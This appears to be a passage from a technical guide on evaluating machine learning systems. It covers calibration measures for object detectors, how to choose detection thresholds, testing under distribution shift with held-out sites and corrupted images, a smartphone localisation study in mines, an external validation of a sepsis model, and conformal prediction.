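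A box can count as correct even if it is badly placed. Oksuz and colleagues therefore proposed a localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE), under which confidence should equal precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes. If 90% of a group's boxes are correct, with a mean IoU of 0.8, their confidence should be 0.72. They compute the error for each class and average the results, so that common classes don't dominate.

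A later variant, LaECE₀, drops the IoU limit and defines each box's ideal confidence as its IoU. A car boxed with an IoU of 0.48 should then get a confidence of 0.48, whereas D-ECE with a limit of 0.5 counts the box as false. This makes the confidence more informative about position but less suitable for a threshold based on costs, because the cost formula uses the probability that the object is there. Under LaECE₀, a confidence of 0.5 could mean that a car is certainly there but the box fits it poorly, or that there is an even chance of a car and the box fits it perfectly if it is there.

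### The objects without boxes

Suppose 100 pedestrians cross in front of a test car. The detector detects 85 of them and also outputs 5 false boxes. D-ECE is calculated only from those 90 boxes, so it leaves out the 15 pedestrians the detector missed.

Raising the threshold can even make the figure look better. Say that 40 of the boxes have a confidence of 0.99 and are all right, while the other 50 have a confidence of 0.83 and 45 of them are right (again invented):

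| | All 90 boxes | Only boxes above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 15 | 60 |
| False boxes | 5 | 0 |
| D-ECE | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Squared error including misses | 19.7 | 60.0 |

The last row is a measure from *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (Conde, Lopes and Premebida, 2023). It adds (1 − confidence)² for every right box, confidence² for every false one, and 1 for every miss. When Conde and colleagues blurred test photographs and added noise, this total rose steadily as the damage got worse, while D-ECE rose slightly and then fell. They define D-ECE as a sum over boxes, so part of the fall may come from the detector reporting fewer boxes. They also tested recalibration, which changes the confidence of existing boxes but can't add a box for a pedestrian the detector missed. On undamaged images, one recalibration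 method improved D-ECE but none of the three measures that include misses.

Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, tested several detection transformers at every threshold from 0 to 1. AP was best near 0, where the detector discards nothing, while D-ECE and LaECE₀ were best near 1, where it discards almost everything.

The choice matters particularly for these detectors, which output hundreds of boxes per image. Park and colleagues show that training pushes them to put an honest confidence on one box per object and a confidence near 0 on the rest, even though many of those spare boxes are well placed. Training also counts errors on background boxes for less, commonly a tenth. If a box has a probability P of being the one that training pairs with the object, the confidence that minimises the expected loss is

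P / (P + 0.1 × (1 − P)).

At P = 0.5 this is 0.91, so a box with an even chance has every incentive to look nearly certain.

Park and colleagues' own measure averages over real objects instead of boxes. For each object, it takes the mean confidence of the boxes that overlap it enough and computes a Brier score. An object with no such box gets the maximum penalty. The best threshold under this measure was about 0.3 for one detector and about 0.5 for another. However, a false box on an empty stretch of road overlaps no object and doesn't change the score, so the measure can't replace a count of false boxes.

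### Two earlier papers that changed the method

In newer studies, researchers take for granted the main lessons of Oksuz and colleagues (2023) and Kuzucu and colleagues (2024).

Oksuz and colleagues wanted a "self-aware" detector that rejects images it can't handle and gives calibrated confidence on the rest. For each of two uses, everyday scenes and driving, they assembled 45,000 familiar and 110,000 foreign images, and added artificially corrupted copies of the familiar ones. They decided whether to reject an image by averaging the uncertainty of its three most confident boxes. This separated familiar from foreign images with an AUROC of at least 0.94, except in everyday scenes when the foreign images resembled familiar ones, where it was about 0.84 to 0.86. The foreign images contained none of the objects the detector knew. Ordinary images of an empty road don't either, so a car that used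 this rule might reject them.

They also showed that padding a detector's output easily distorts its measured calibration. Adding one-pixel boxes with a confidence of 0, which are always false and therefore perfectly calibrated, lowered the calibration error (LaECE) without changing AP. To prevent this, they set a confidence threshold for each class on validation data and discarded all detections below it.

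That threshold doesn't necessarily suit new data. One of their driving detectors was trained on one image collection, which was also used to set its thresholds, and then tested on 45,000 images from another. Its calibration error (LaECE) was only 0.095, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) lists its miss rate in that test as 58.1%, even though an IoU of 0.1 was enough for a match.

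In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) found that most papers measured D-ECE on boxes with a confidence above 0.3 but AP on the 100 most confident boxes in each image, although a car would use only one of these settings at a time. The choice of threshold also affected the D-ECE ranking, with one of five detectors ranking worst at 0.3 and best at 0.7.

The comparison had favoured elaborate methods that build calibration into training. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated an ordinary detector, D-DETR, with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, both fitted on held-out images of the same kind as the test images:

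| Detector, tested on COCO | D-ECE | AP |
|---|---|---|
| D-DETR, unchanged | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| Cal-DETR, trained for calibration | 0.087 | 0.444 |
| D-DETR with isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.441 |
| D-DETR with Platt scaling | 0.009 | 0.441 |
| D-DETR with isotonic regression fitted on another dataset | 0.142 | 0.441 |

The bottom row explains much of the earlier result. Previous studies had fitted their simple methods on a different dataset from the one they tested on, which made those methods look weak. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, poor training also contributed. With larger images and four times as much training, plain D-DETR had a lower D-ECE than Cal-DETR.

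Simple recalibration improves only the calibration measure the developer fits it to. The Platt scaling that cut D-ECE to 0.009 raised LaECE from 0.132 to 0.163. A team therefore has to decide what the detector's confidence scores should mean before recalibrating them.

### Repaired confidence in fog

To measure detection itself, Kuzucu and colleagues used the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

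LRP = (false boxes + misses + total position error) / (false boxes + misses + right boxes).

In the version of LRP without an IoU limit, the position error of a correct box is 1 − IoU. If the 85 correct boxes in the pedestrian example have a mean IoU of 0.8, LRP is (5 + 15 + 17)/105, or 0.35. With the threshold at 0.9, LRP rises to 0.68, while D-ECE falls.

They fitted isotonic regression on clear street images and then tested D-DETR on clear images and on images with artificial fog. Lower is better throughout:

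| | LaECE₀ before | LaECE₀ after | LRP before | LRP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.572 | 0.568 |
| Fog | 0.185 | 0.100 | 0.694 | 0.695 |

Recalibration nearly halved the calibration error in fog without any foggy images to learn from, but detection remained much worse than in clear air. Before recalibration, the calibration error was lower in fog than in clear conditions, so someone who looked only at calibration error might have concluded that fog helped. However, recalibrating with isotonic regression slightly raised the calibration error (LaECE₀) on everyday photographs from another source, from 0.164 to 0.172.

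### What the 2026 work adds

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 3D detection, where a box has a position in metres. It tested one detector that uses six cameras and one that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A box counts as correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the object's centre, and its position score falls linearly from 1 at the object's centre to 0 at 2 metres. A box centred 1.9 metres from a pedestrian's true position therefore counts as correct under D-ECE, even though that can be the distance between the pavement and the car's lane.

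Their method recalibrates each box according to how familiar it is. The detector represents every candidate object internally as a list of 256 numbers. A separate model learns how those lists are distributed for correctly detected objects in training, and a box with an unusual list gets a different correction. The researchers compared this method with ordinary isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class.

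Under artificial weather and sensor damage, the camera detector's D-ECE was 0.130 without recalibration, 0.074 with the ordinary method and 0.072 with the new one, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary method. The new method's advantage over the ordinary one was larger with everything fitted on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore, where it reduced D-ECE from 0.051 to 0.036. Fitting each class separately cut the D-ECE of isotonic regression from 0.099 to 0.019 on undamaged lidar data. All these figures are averages over twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, so they don't measure either detector's calibration at the single threshold a car would use.

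#### When the object is tiny

Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared images from drones, in which a person may be 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the predicted box is off by 2 pixels horizontally and 1 pixel vertically, its IoU is 0.30. The same shift on a person of 32 by 96 pixels gives an IoU of 0.87. Training a detector to lower its confidence whenever the IoU is poor therefore lowers its confidence in good detections of small people. In their tests, such training raised the calibration error LaECE, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 in the images with the lowest contrast.

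They replaced IoU with a score that equals e^(−d/15.6) for boxes of equal size, where d is the distance between their centres in pixels. The constant 15.6 is the typical size of a person in their training images. Both boxes above now score 0.87. Of the detections that had failed the IoU limit of 0.5 and had no other person nearby, 83.8% passed the same limit on the new score. Training with the new score gave better calibration than training with IoU, at almost the same AP.

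But the new score is lenient. A box 10 pixels to the side of a person 4 pixels wide doesn't touch her, yet it scores 0.53 and counts as correct. That may be fine for a rescue team, which will search the area anyway, but not for a drone that has to avoid her. Changing the matching rule can greatly change the share of detections counted as correct for the same detector, so a requirement needs to state the rule and the reason for it.

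#### A threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues left a standard detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and varied only its threshold. They allowed it to miss 20% of the objects in an image on average. For each kind of weather, they took n labelled images, computed the average share R of objects missed, and chose the highest threshold for which

R × n/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20.

The extra terms allow for chance. With 99 images, R may be at most 0.192. The expected share of missed objects then stays within 20%, provided new images come from the same weather and the same kind of source.

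On real traffic photographs, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. On another dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and bringing misses back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. This meets the limit on misses, but a car could hardly drive on such output. No threshold could meet a much stricter limit, because the detector produced no usable box for 11% to 18% of the objects. Using separate thresholds also requires the system to identify the weather, and the team's camera-based estimators couldn't reliably detect fog.

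Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest fixing how many false boxes are worth accepting to avoid one miss instead. If that number is λ, the car should keep a box when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is the earlier formula with the loss from a false alarm set to 1. By this standard, separate thresholds for each type of weather brought no gain, with total losses between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of a single threshold. That makes sense, since fog changes how many objects the detector finds but not how bad it is to miss one.

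The rule depends on probabilities being well calibrated near the cut. At λ = 10 the cut is 9.1%, but in fog 17% of the boxes with probabilities near that value were real, so the car would discard some boxes worth keeping. The team has not yet added a guarantee on misses to this rule.

Many developers choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances precision and recall. The same calculation shows that, for this detector, choosing that threshold amounts to treating a miss as about 1.8 times as bad as a false box. Few people would defend that ratio for pedestrians.

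### Should a dangerous miss count for more?

Giving every miss the same weight ignores how dangerous each one is. Suppose two detectors each miss 15 of 100 pedestrians. The first misses only people more than 60 metres away, and detects them a second or two later. The second detector's misses include five people who are 15 metres ahead in the car's lane. The second detector is less safe, even though the miss rates are equal.

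One way to weight misses is to compare the person's distance from the car with the car's stopping distance. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 69 metres from 100 km/h. Missing someone 60 metres ahead is recoverable at the lower speed and possibly fatal at the higher one. Distance alone isn't enough, because a person 5 metres away on the pavement may be in less danger than a child 20 metres ahead who is stepping out between parked cars.

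A more direct method measures how a missed object changes the car's plan. The tester runs the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, twice on the same scene, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output. The miss gets no weight if the two plans are the same and a lot of weight if the second plan leads through a pedestrian.

The objection to such weights is that they depend on the planner. If a planner brakes at every crossing, its plan is the same whether or not the detector finds the pedestrian, so missing her carries no weight. The same is true of a planner so bad that it drives on even when she is detected, which makes the detector look perfect. A planner update that lets the car pass closer to the kerb changes the weight of old misses, although the detector is the same. A supplier that sells one detector to three customers with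 different planners would get three scores for it.

This objection is convincing against using planner-based weights as the only measure of a detector, but much weaker against weights based on stopping distance, which depends on speed, brakes and reaction time. A tester can separately count the objects missed in the area the car could reach before it stops, whatever path it chooses. The maker of the whole car should also run the planner comparison, and repeat it whenever the planner changes, because the product still fails if the detector and planner fail together.

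Any weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If only 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians stand in the dangerous area, finding all 200 supports only the claim that the miss rate there is below about 1.5%, however well the detector does on the other 9,800.

### A procedure for one fixed setting

1. Choose the matching rule according to what the car or drone will do with a box. Taylor and colleagues, for instance, accept a car labelled as a truck, because that confusion isn't a missed vehicle.

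2. Split the labelled data by place and drive, so that near-identical frames don't end up on both sides. Use one part for recalibration and for choosing the threshold, and keep the other for the test.

3. Recalibrate first and set the threshold afterwards, because recalibration changes the scores that the threshold applies to. Derive the threshold from the price of a miss, record that price, and then leave the threshold alone.

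4. Run the complete detector on the test part, including the step that removes duplicate boxes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that such processing turned one detector's underconfidence into overconfidence.

5. Save the boxes above the threshold and compute every figure from that one list: the miss rate, the precision and the false boxes per image, the position error, and D-ECE or LaECE. Kuzucu and colleagues do this for Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested. At its chosen thresholds it found 77.3% of the objects, 89.9% of its boxes were right, their mean IoU was 0.812, and confidence differed from IoU by 0.193 on average. Its AP of 0.645 conveys none of that.

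6. Give the same figures by distance, by object size and for each operating condition, with the number of real objects in each group. Position error covers only the objects that the detector found, so it can improve when the hardest ones go missing.

7. If the requirement counts encounters, follow each pedestrian through the video, because a miss rate per image doesn't give the miss rate per encounter.

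8. If the detector fails in fog, choose a new threshold on separate foggy images and test it on fresh ones. Adjusting it on the test images until they pass uses up the only independent evidence.

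## Testing under the changes that deployment will bring

Besides fog, a deployed detector will encounter new streets, replacement cameras and next year's cars. Developers typically keep a random part of their labelled data for testing, so the same hospitals, cameras and people appear in both the training and test sets. The test therefore can't show how the detector performs when one of them changes.

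### Holding out whole groups

The remedy is to keep a complete group out of training and test on it:

1. List what will differ between the training data and the period of use: sites, devices, people, seasons, and how common each condition is. The operating conditions in the requirement are a good starting point.
2. For each item, hold out a whole unit, such as every scan from one hospital, every recording from one phone, or everything after a certain date. All records of one patient or one drive stay on the same side.
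3. If there are several units, hold out each in turn. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) did this for detectors of machine-written text, with nine kinds of text for training and the tenth for testing. The standard detector fell well short of its ordinary score in all ten rounds.
4. Use a different held-out unit for choosing settings. A team that tunes its model on the test hospital no longer has a new hospital to test on.
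5. Report every unit separately, with its number of cases, and add a test in which several changes coincide. An average of 80% could come from two sites at 80%, or from one at 95% and one at 65%.

The number of units tested, such as hospitals, limits what the test can establish. Testing on ten thousand scans from one new hospital gives a good estimate of the system's performance there but little information about its performance at the next. If hospitals resemble random draws from one population, the chance that the system performs worse at the next hospital than at any tested so far is 1 in 4 after three hospitals and 1 in 20 after 19.

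A lower score at a new site also doesn't prove that the change of site caused the drop, because the new site may be harder for any model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real changes in conditions, includes a test of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. The model was trained on European fields and tested on fields elsewhere, including North America. Densely growing wheat is harder for any model, so the paper compares two models on the same new fields, one trained without fields of that kind and one trained with some. The first reached 49.6% accuracy and the second 63.3%, so unfamiliarity accounted for about 14 points.

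### Real changes and artificial ones

Some results from WILDS show how large the drops can be:

| Task | What was new | Score without the change | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs (F1) | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Completing code (accuracy) | Project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

On the tumour slides, results at the new hospital varied across repeated trainings of the same model, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a single run could easily have suggested a much smaller or much larger drop. Training methods designed to cope with changed conditions rarely helped on the ten datasets.

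WILDS can't show how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets that had them. They also describe changes that caused no appreciable drop, including driving photographs from new locations. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports that most classifiers lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy on a second CIFAR-10 test set, even though it was collected by the original protocol.

The alternative is to damage existing test images artificially. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. The result, ImageNet-C, became the standard test of this kind. For each kind of damage, they calculated

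corruption error = Σ errors at the five strengths / Σ errors of AlexNet at the same strengths,

where AlexNet is an older network that serves as the yardstick. ResNet-50 scored 66% in artificial fog and 76.7% on average. But it also made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged photographs, so its better score didn't mean that damage affected it less. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured the increase in errors instead, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

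Testers can control artificial damage. They can use the same street scene with and without fog, knowing the right answer, and thicken the fog until misses exceed the limit. Testing at a new hospital changes many things at once, so a drop in performance is hard to attribute to one cause. But only testing there covers the combination of changes that people will actually meet, including those nobody thought to simulate.

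*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods which worked against artificial image damage brought little or no consistent gain on real changes. Larger training sets helped more broadly, but only a little. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to current models, because images from the web already contain blur and compression damage. It offers six new distortions instead. A model that handles blur because it was trained on blurred images is still useful on such images, but its score is poor evidence of how it will handle damage that was not in its training data.

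Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two kinds of test directly. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear images, and correlated their scores on artificial damage with their scores in real bad weather:

| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation across models |
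|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial damage is good for discarding weak candidates early, but the figure in the requirement has to come from real conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that nobody needs to photograph bad weather. That is too strong, because artificial fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (0.349²), less than artificial frost does. Even a perfect correlation would only preserve the order of the models, and all of them could still miss twice as many pedestrians in real fog as in artificial fog.

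Each kind of change needs its own test, as results from satellite imagery show. Doerksen and Kerner's *EarthShift* (2026) tested eight pretrained models on 11 tasks with five kinds of real change, including new regions, periods and sensors. The models performed around 20% worse after a change, whatever their size or training. When the models were fully retrained for each task, each of the top three ranked first on one or two of the five kinds of change. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026) also found that pretrained models generalise poorly to new regions.

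### Two mines and 34 months

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) tests one system under a series of changes. The system helps a lost person find their position underground with an ordinary smartphone. Ore slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a neural network is meant to recognise each stretch of gallery from up to 14 seconds of readings. This is hard because the distortions are about as small as the phone's measurement error.

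In a historic silver mine in Germany, two people carried three phones past 49 markers, mostly about 25 metres apart. Counting walking direction, the network had 95 locations to choose from. The team measured precision for each location and averaged the results. Its tests became harder in four stages:

1. a random split of the recordings;
2. a phone that contributed nothing to training;
3. a person who contributed nothing to training, on a phone that was also new;
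4. a return to the mine 34 months later, with a phone released after the training recordings.

The team trained 112 configurations, meaning combinations of settings such as network size and type of input, under each of the first three:

| | Median precision | Typical overstatement by the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.992 | |
| New phone | 0.797 | 0.14 |
| New person and phone | 0.532 | 0.41 |

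The last column is the median of the differences within each configuration, which is why it doesn't equal the difference between the medians.

Near-duplicate windows caused much of the inflation in the test results. When 14-second windows start one reading apart, neighbours share 699 of their 700 readings, and a random split distributes them across the training and test sets. The network is then tested on windows nearly identical to ones it trained on, much as if successive video frames of the same pedestrian had been split between the two sets.

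Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those that ranked higher on it also tended to rank lower on the new phone (correlation −0.56) and the new person (−0.65). The phone's tilt was a particularly misleading input. In a second mine, which had produced uranium, adding tilt to the three magnetic readings raised precision by 0.010 on the random split but cut it by 0.202 on a new phone. Perhaps the network had learned how particular people hold particular phones.

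The overall pattern was the same in the uranium mine, with best results of 0.999, 0.826 and 0.611 in the first three stages. But each person there always carried the same phones, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

The team left the models unchanged for the return visit, when only 42 of the 95 locations were still accessible. With the best type of input, models trained without the surveyor's data had a median precision of 0.422 on those locations, compared with 0.656 in the original test and 0.024 for guessing. Scoring all 95 locations would have given 0.187, a fall of 47 points, but half of that fall would have occurred only because 53 locations had no recordings. Real change in the magnetic signatures accounts for at most the other 23 points, because the old markers had gone and the team had to reconstruct their positions, which made some labels wrong.

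Scoring only the accessible locations can hide a different failure, in which many predictions point to places where nobody has walked. With one type of input, this was true of 41% of predictions, even though precision was a competitive 0.355. Platte and colleagues therefore require that share to be reported alongside precision.

### A rule for the unlucky training run

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the same configuration produces a different model each time. Platte and colleagues base their release decision on a weak run instead of the average one. They train a configuration many times and find the 5% quantile, the precision that 95% of the runs exceed. This precision must be more than k times the chance level, with k set to 5 or 10. On the return visit, the share of predictions for absent locations must also stay below 28%, half of what guessing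 would produce, in 95% of the runs.

Two configurations, both tested on a new phone in the silver mine, show what the rule catches:

| | Stable configuration | Unstable configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 299 | 77 |
| Median precision | 0.953 | 0.422 |
| 5% quantile | 0.949 | 0.0003 |
| Quantile as a multiple of chance | 90 | 0.03 |

In the unstable configuration, 34 of the 77 runs collapsed, naming the same location for every input. The other 43 scored between 0.067 and 0.746. The mean of all 77 was 0.325, about 31 times the chance level. A standard test of that mean gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, so a mean this high would almost never occur if the true mean were at the chance level. The configuration would therefore have passed a test of its mean, even though 44% of its runs produced a useless model.

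A team needs at least 59 runs to put a lower bound on the 5% quantile with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. The worst result of the 59 is that bound. For this system, the runs would take about 22 hours on one graphics processor.

The rule matters less to a maker that tests the exact model it installs, because a model that names one location for everything is easy to spot and discard. It matters more if the maker trains a new model for every site, or if the published figure comes from a different run. In the uranium mine, one configuration scored 0.825 in its original run, but 78 repeats had a median of 0.648. The surviving records don't show whether luck or a different test set-up caused the gap.

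The quantile also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of locations, which is larger than the variation between repeated runs. On the return visit, the middle half of the repeated runs typically lay within 0.015 of each other, while a different mix of locations could move the result by about 0.08 either way. All the recordings came from two walks by one person.

A requirement set as a multiple of chance is also lenient for a rescue. On the return visit, the stable configuration passed even at k = 10, with a 5% quantile of 0.392 against a required minimum of 0.238. At that precision, about six in ten reports of a typical location are wrong, and half of the wrong answers were at least four stretches (nominally 100 metres) away. A better requirement would be based on the largest location error a rescue team can tolerate.

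### Confidence under changed conditions

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if confidence fell with it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using images, text and advertising data with increasing distortion. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method of estimating confidence. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but much less well as the distortion grew. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks held up best on most tasks, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

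Temperature scaling can leave a model overconfident when conditions change, because it applies the same adjustment in all conditions. Suppose outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog (invented figures). A temperature fitted in clear weather leaves the 0.9 unchanged, so these outputs still have a confidence of 0.9 in fog, where only 60% of them are right.

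Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same weakness in 16 image models used for satellite pictures. They kept each model fixed, trained a simple classifier on its features, and added artificial cloud to the images at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 at level 3 and 0.15 at level 5. ECE was about 0.04 on clear images but between 0.32 and 0.82 at level 5, nearly always because the models were overconfident. At level 3, temperature scaling did not reduce the average ECE of the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

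A buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the model with the best calibration on clear images, because that was almost unrelated to calibration at level 3. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Averaging five classifiers helped only partly, possibly because all five shared the same fixed features. Ovadia and colleagues averaged fully separate networks and found a larger benefit.

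Thick cloud also makes it harder to choose which outputs need human review. On clear images, withholding the least confident 10% of outputs raised accuracy among the rest. Under thick cloud it did not, because wrong answers had confidence scores as high as right ones. At level 5, the cloud covers the whole image and nobody could be expected to label it, but a reliable system would give its answers low confidence scores.

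Cloud this thick is an extreme case. Recalibrating on clear images still helped in the milder test of street images in fog. A tester therefore has to measure calibration separately on each held-out site, device and period.

### When a condition becomes rarer

If a condition becomes rarer or more common but looks the same on scans, the system's stated probabilities can be corrected exactly. Suppose the condition affects 10% of patients where the developer calibrated the system and 1% at a new clinic. Of 200 scans given a probability of 50% at the original site, 100 show the condition and 100 do not. Among the same total number of patients at the new clinic, the condition is a tenth as common and healthy patients are 1.1 times as common (99% instead of 90%). The group now contains 10 scans with the condition and 110 without, so the true probability is 10/120, or about 8%.

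The general formula uses odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = stated odds × (new odds of the condition / old odds of the condition).

Here the factor is (1/99)/(10/90), or 1/11, so stated odds of 1 become 1/11, a probability of 1/12. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

If a hospital wants to act whenever the true probability exceeds 1%, it can either raise its operating threshold at the new clinic to a stated probability of 10%, or correct the probabilities and keep the threshold at 1%. Correcting the probabilities and also raising the threshold would apply the correction twice and miss patients.

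The formula assumes pure label shift, which is often doubtful in medicine. A screening clinic may see fewer cases than an emergency department because it sees them earlier, when they are fainter on the scan. The clinic can check the assumption by comparing the miss rate among its own confirmed cases with the original miss rate.

If nobody knows how common the condition is at the new clinic, the share of scans that raise an alert gives an estimate:

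frequency = (alert share − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate).

The invented X-ray classifier has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If it raises alerts on 2.39% of scans, the estimated prevalence of the condition is (0.0239 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 0.5%. When the condition is rare, a small change in the false alarm rate can make this estimate badly wrong. If the new scanner raises the false alarm rate to 2.5%, alerts rise to 2.89% and the same calculation gives 1.1%, more than twice the true prevalence.

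### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American maker of hospital records software, sold a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%), and for those, only scores from before its onset counted.

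Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct.

Epic replied that the test was hypothetical and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before use. It also objected that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms for ward staff. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed in the test, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is stronger if it includes retraining on local patients. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to do this.

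The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may partly reflect a different definition of sepsis or a different way of counting scores, as well as the change of hospital. Under Koh and colleagues' standard, the fair comparison would be with a model trained partly on Michigan patients and tested on the same stays. For a hospital deciding whether to switch on the alarm, the cause of the gap matters less than the 67% of sepsis cases the model missed.

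### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. Instead of one answer with a confidence, it outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 99 labelled cases that played no part in training, it works like this:

1. For each case, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A high score means the model did badly.
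2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, for n cases and an error rate α, take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, output every class whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A scan given a 95% probability of "collapsed lung" gets only that answer, while a scan given 60% gets both answers, so the radiologist can see that the prediction is uncertain.

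The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the model is poor or uncalibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets, which Huang (2026) notes in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* can become uninformative.

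The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases. A system that always outputs "clear" is right on 95% of the invented hospital's scans, so it meets a 90% target without detecting any collapsed lungs. A hospital can prevent this by computing a separate cut-off from collapsed-lung scans, though it would need about 2,000 routine scans to find 99 of them.

New scanners and new patients can break exchangeability. Whether a repair works depends on what has changed:

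| Change | Repair | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions become rarer or more common | A separate cut-off for each class | Each condition still looks the same |
| The mix of inputs changes | Give more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become common | The old data contain every kind, and the weights are right |
| The same input now deserves a different answer | New labelled cases | Labels from the new conditions |
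| Unknown changes over time | Adjust the cut-off after each outcome | Prompt labels |

Weighting old test cases to match the new conditions reduces the effective sample size. Suppose portable scanners produced 20 of 100 old cases but produce 80% of scans at the new site. Each portable case then gets a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 0.25, and the weighted set gives only about as much information as 31 equally weighted cases. If the old data contained no portable scans, no weighting could make up for their absence.

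To keep the miss rate near a 10% target over time, the system raises the cut-off by nine small steps whenever a prediction set misses the right answer and lowers it by one step whenever the set contains it. These adjustments cancel out when 10% of the sets miss. The method meets the target under almost any change, but only as a long-run average. A week of fog can produce many misses that a later, overcautious month offsets in the average.

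Prediction sets sometimes remain reliable even when their guarantee no longer holds. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), mainly a study of failures during the COVID-19 pandemic, also tested online comments, product reviews, forest types and incomes under known changes. The sets still contained the right answer about as often as intended. These four were chosen to check that the paper's warning sign, heavy reliance on a few input features, does not appear when the sets work as intended, so they don't show how often conformal prediction fails. Good average results can also hide poor results for one group. In WILDS, which includes the same comments, a standard model's accuracy on them was 92.2% on average but 56.0% for the worst-served group.

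### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling data at a new site is slow and expensive, so researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs alone. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. This equals its accuracy if the model is calibrated at the new site, but it may not be. Under the heaviest cloud in the satellite tests, the average confidence would have overstated accuracy by several tenths.

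*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) measures how evenly a model's predictions spread over the classes, as well as how confident they are. This can reveal a model that confidently gives the same answer to everything, such as the collapsed models in the mine. Its tests used artificial damage as well as real changes such as sketches and re-collected photographs. A hospital has to be careful with this signal, because when a condition is rare, an accurate model will also answer "clear" for nearly every scan.

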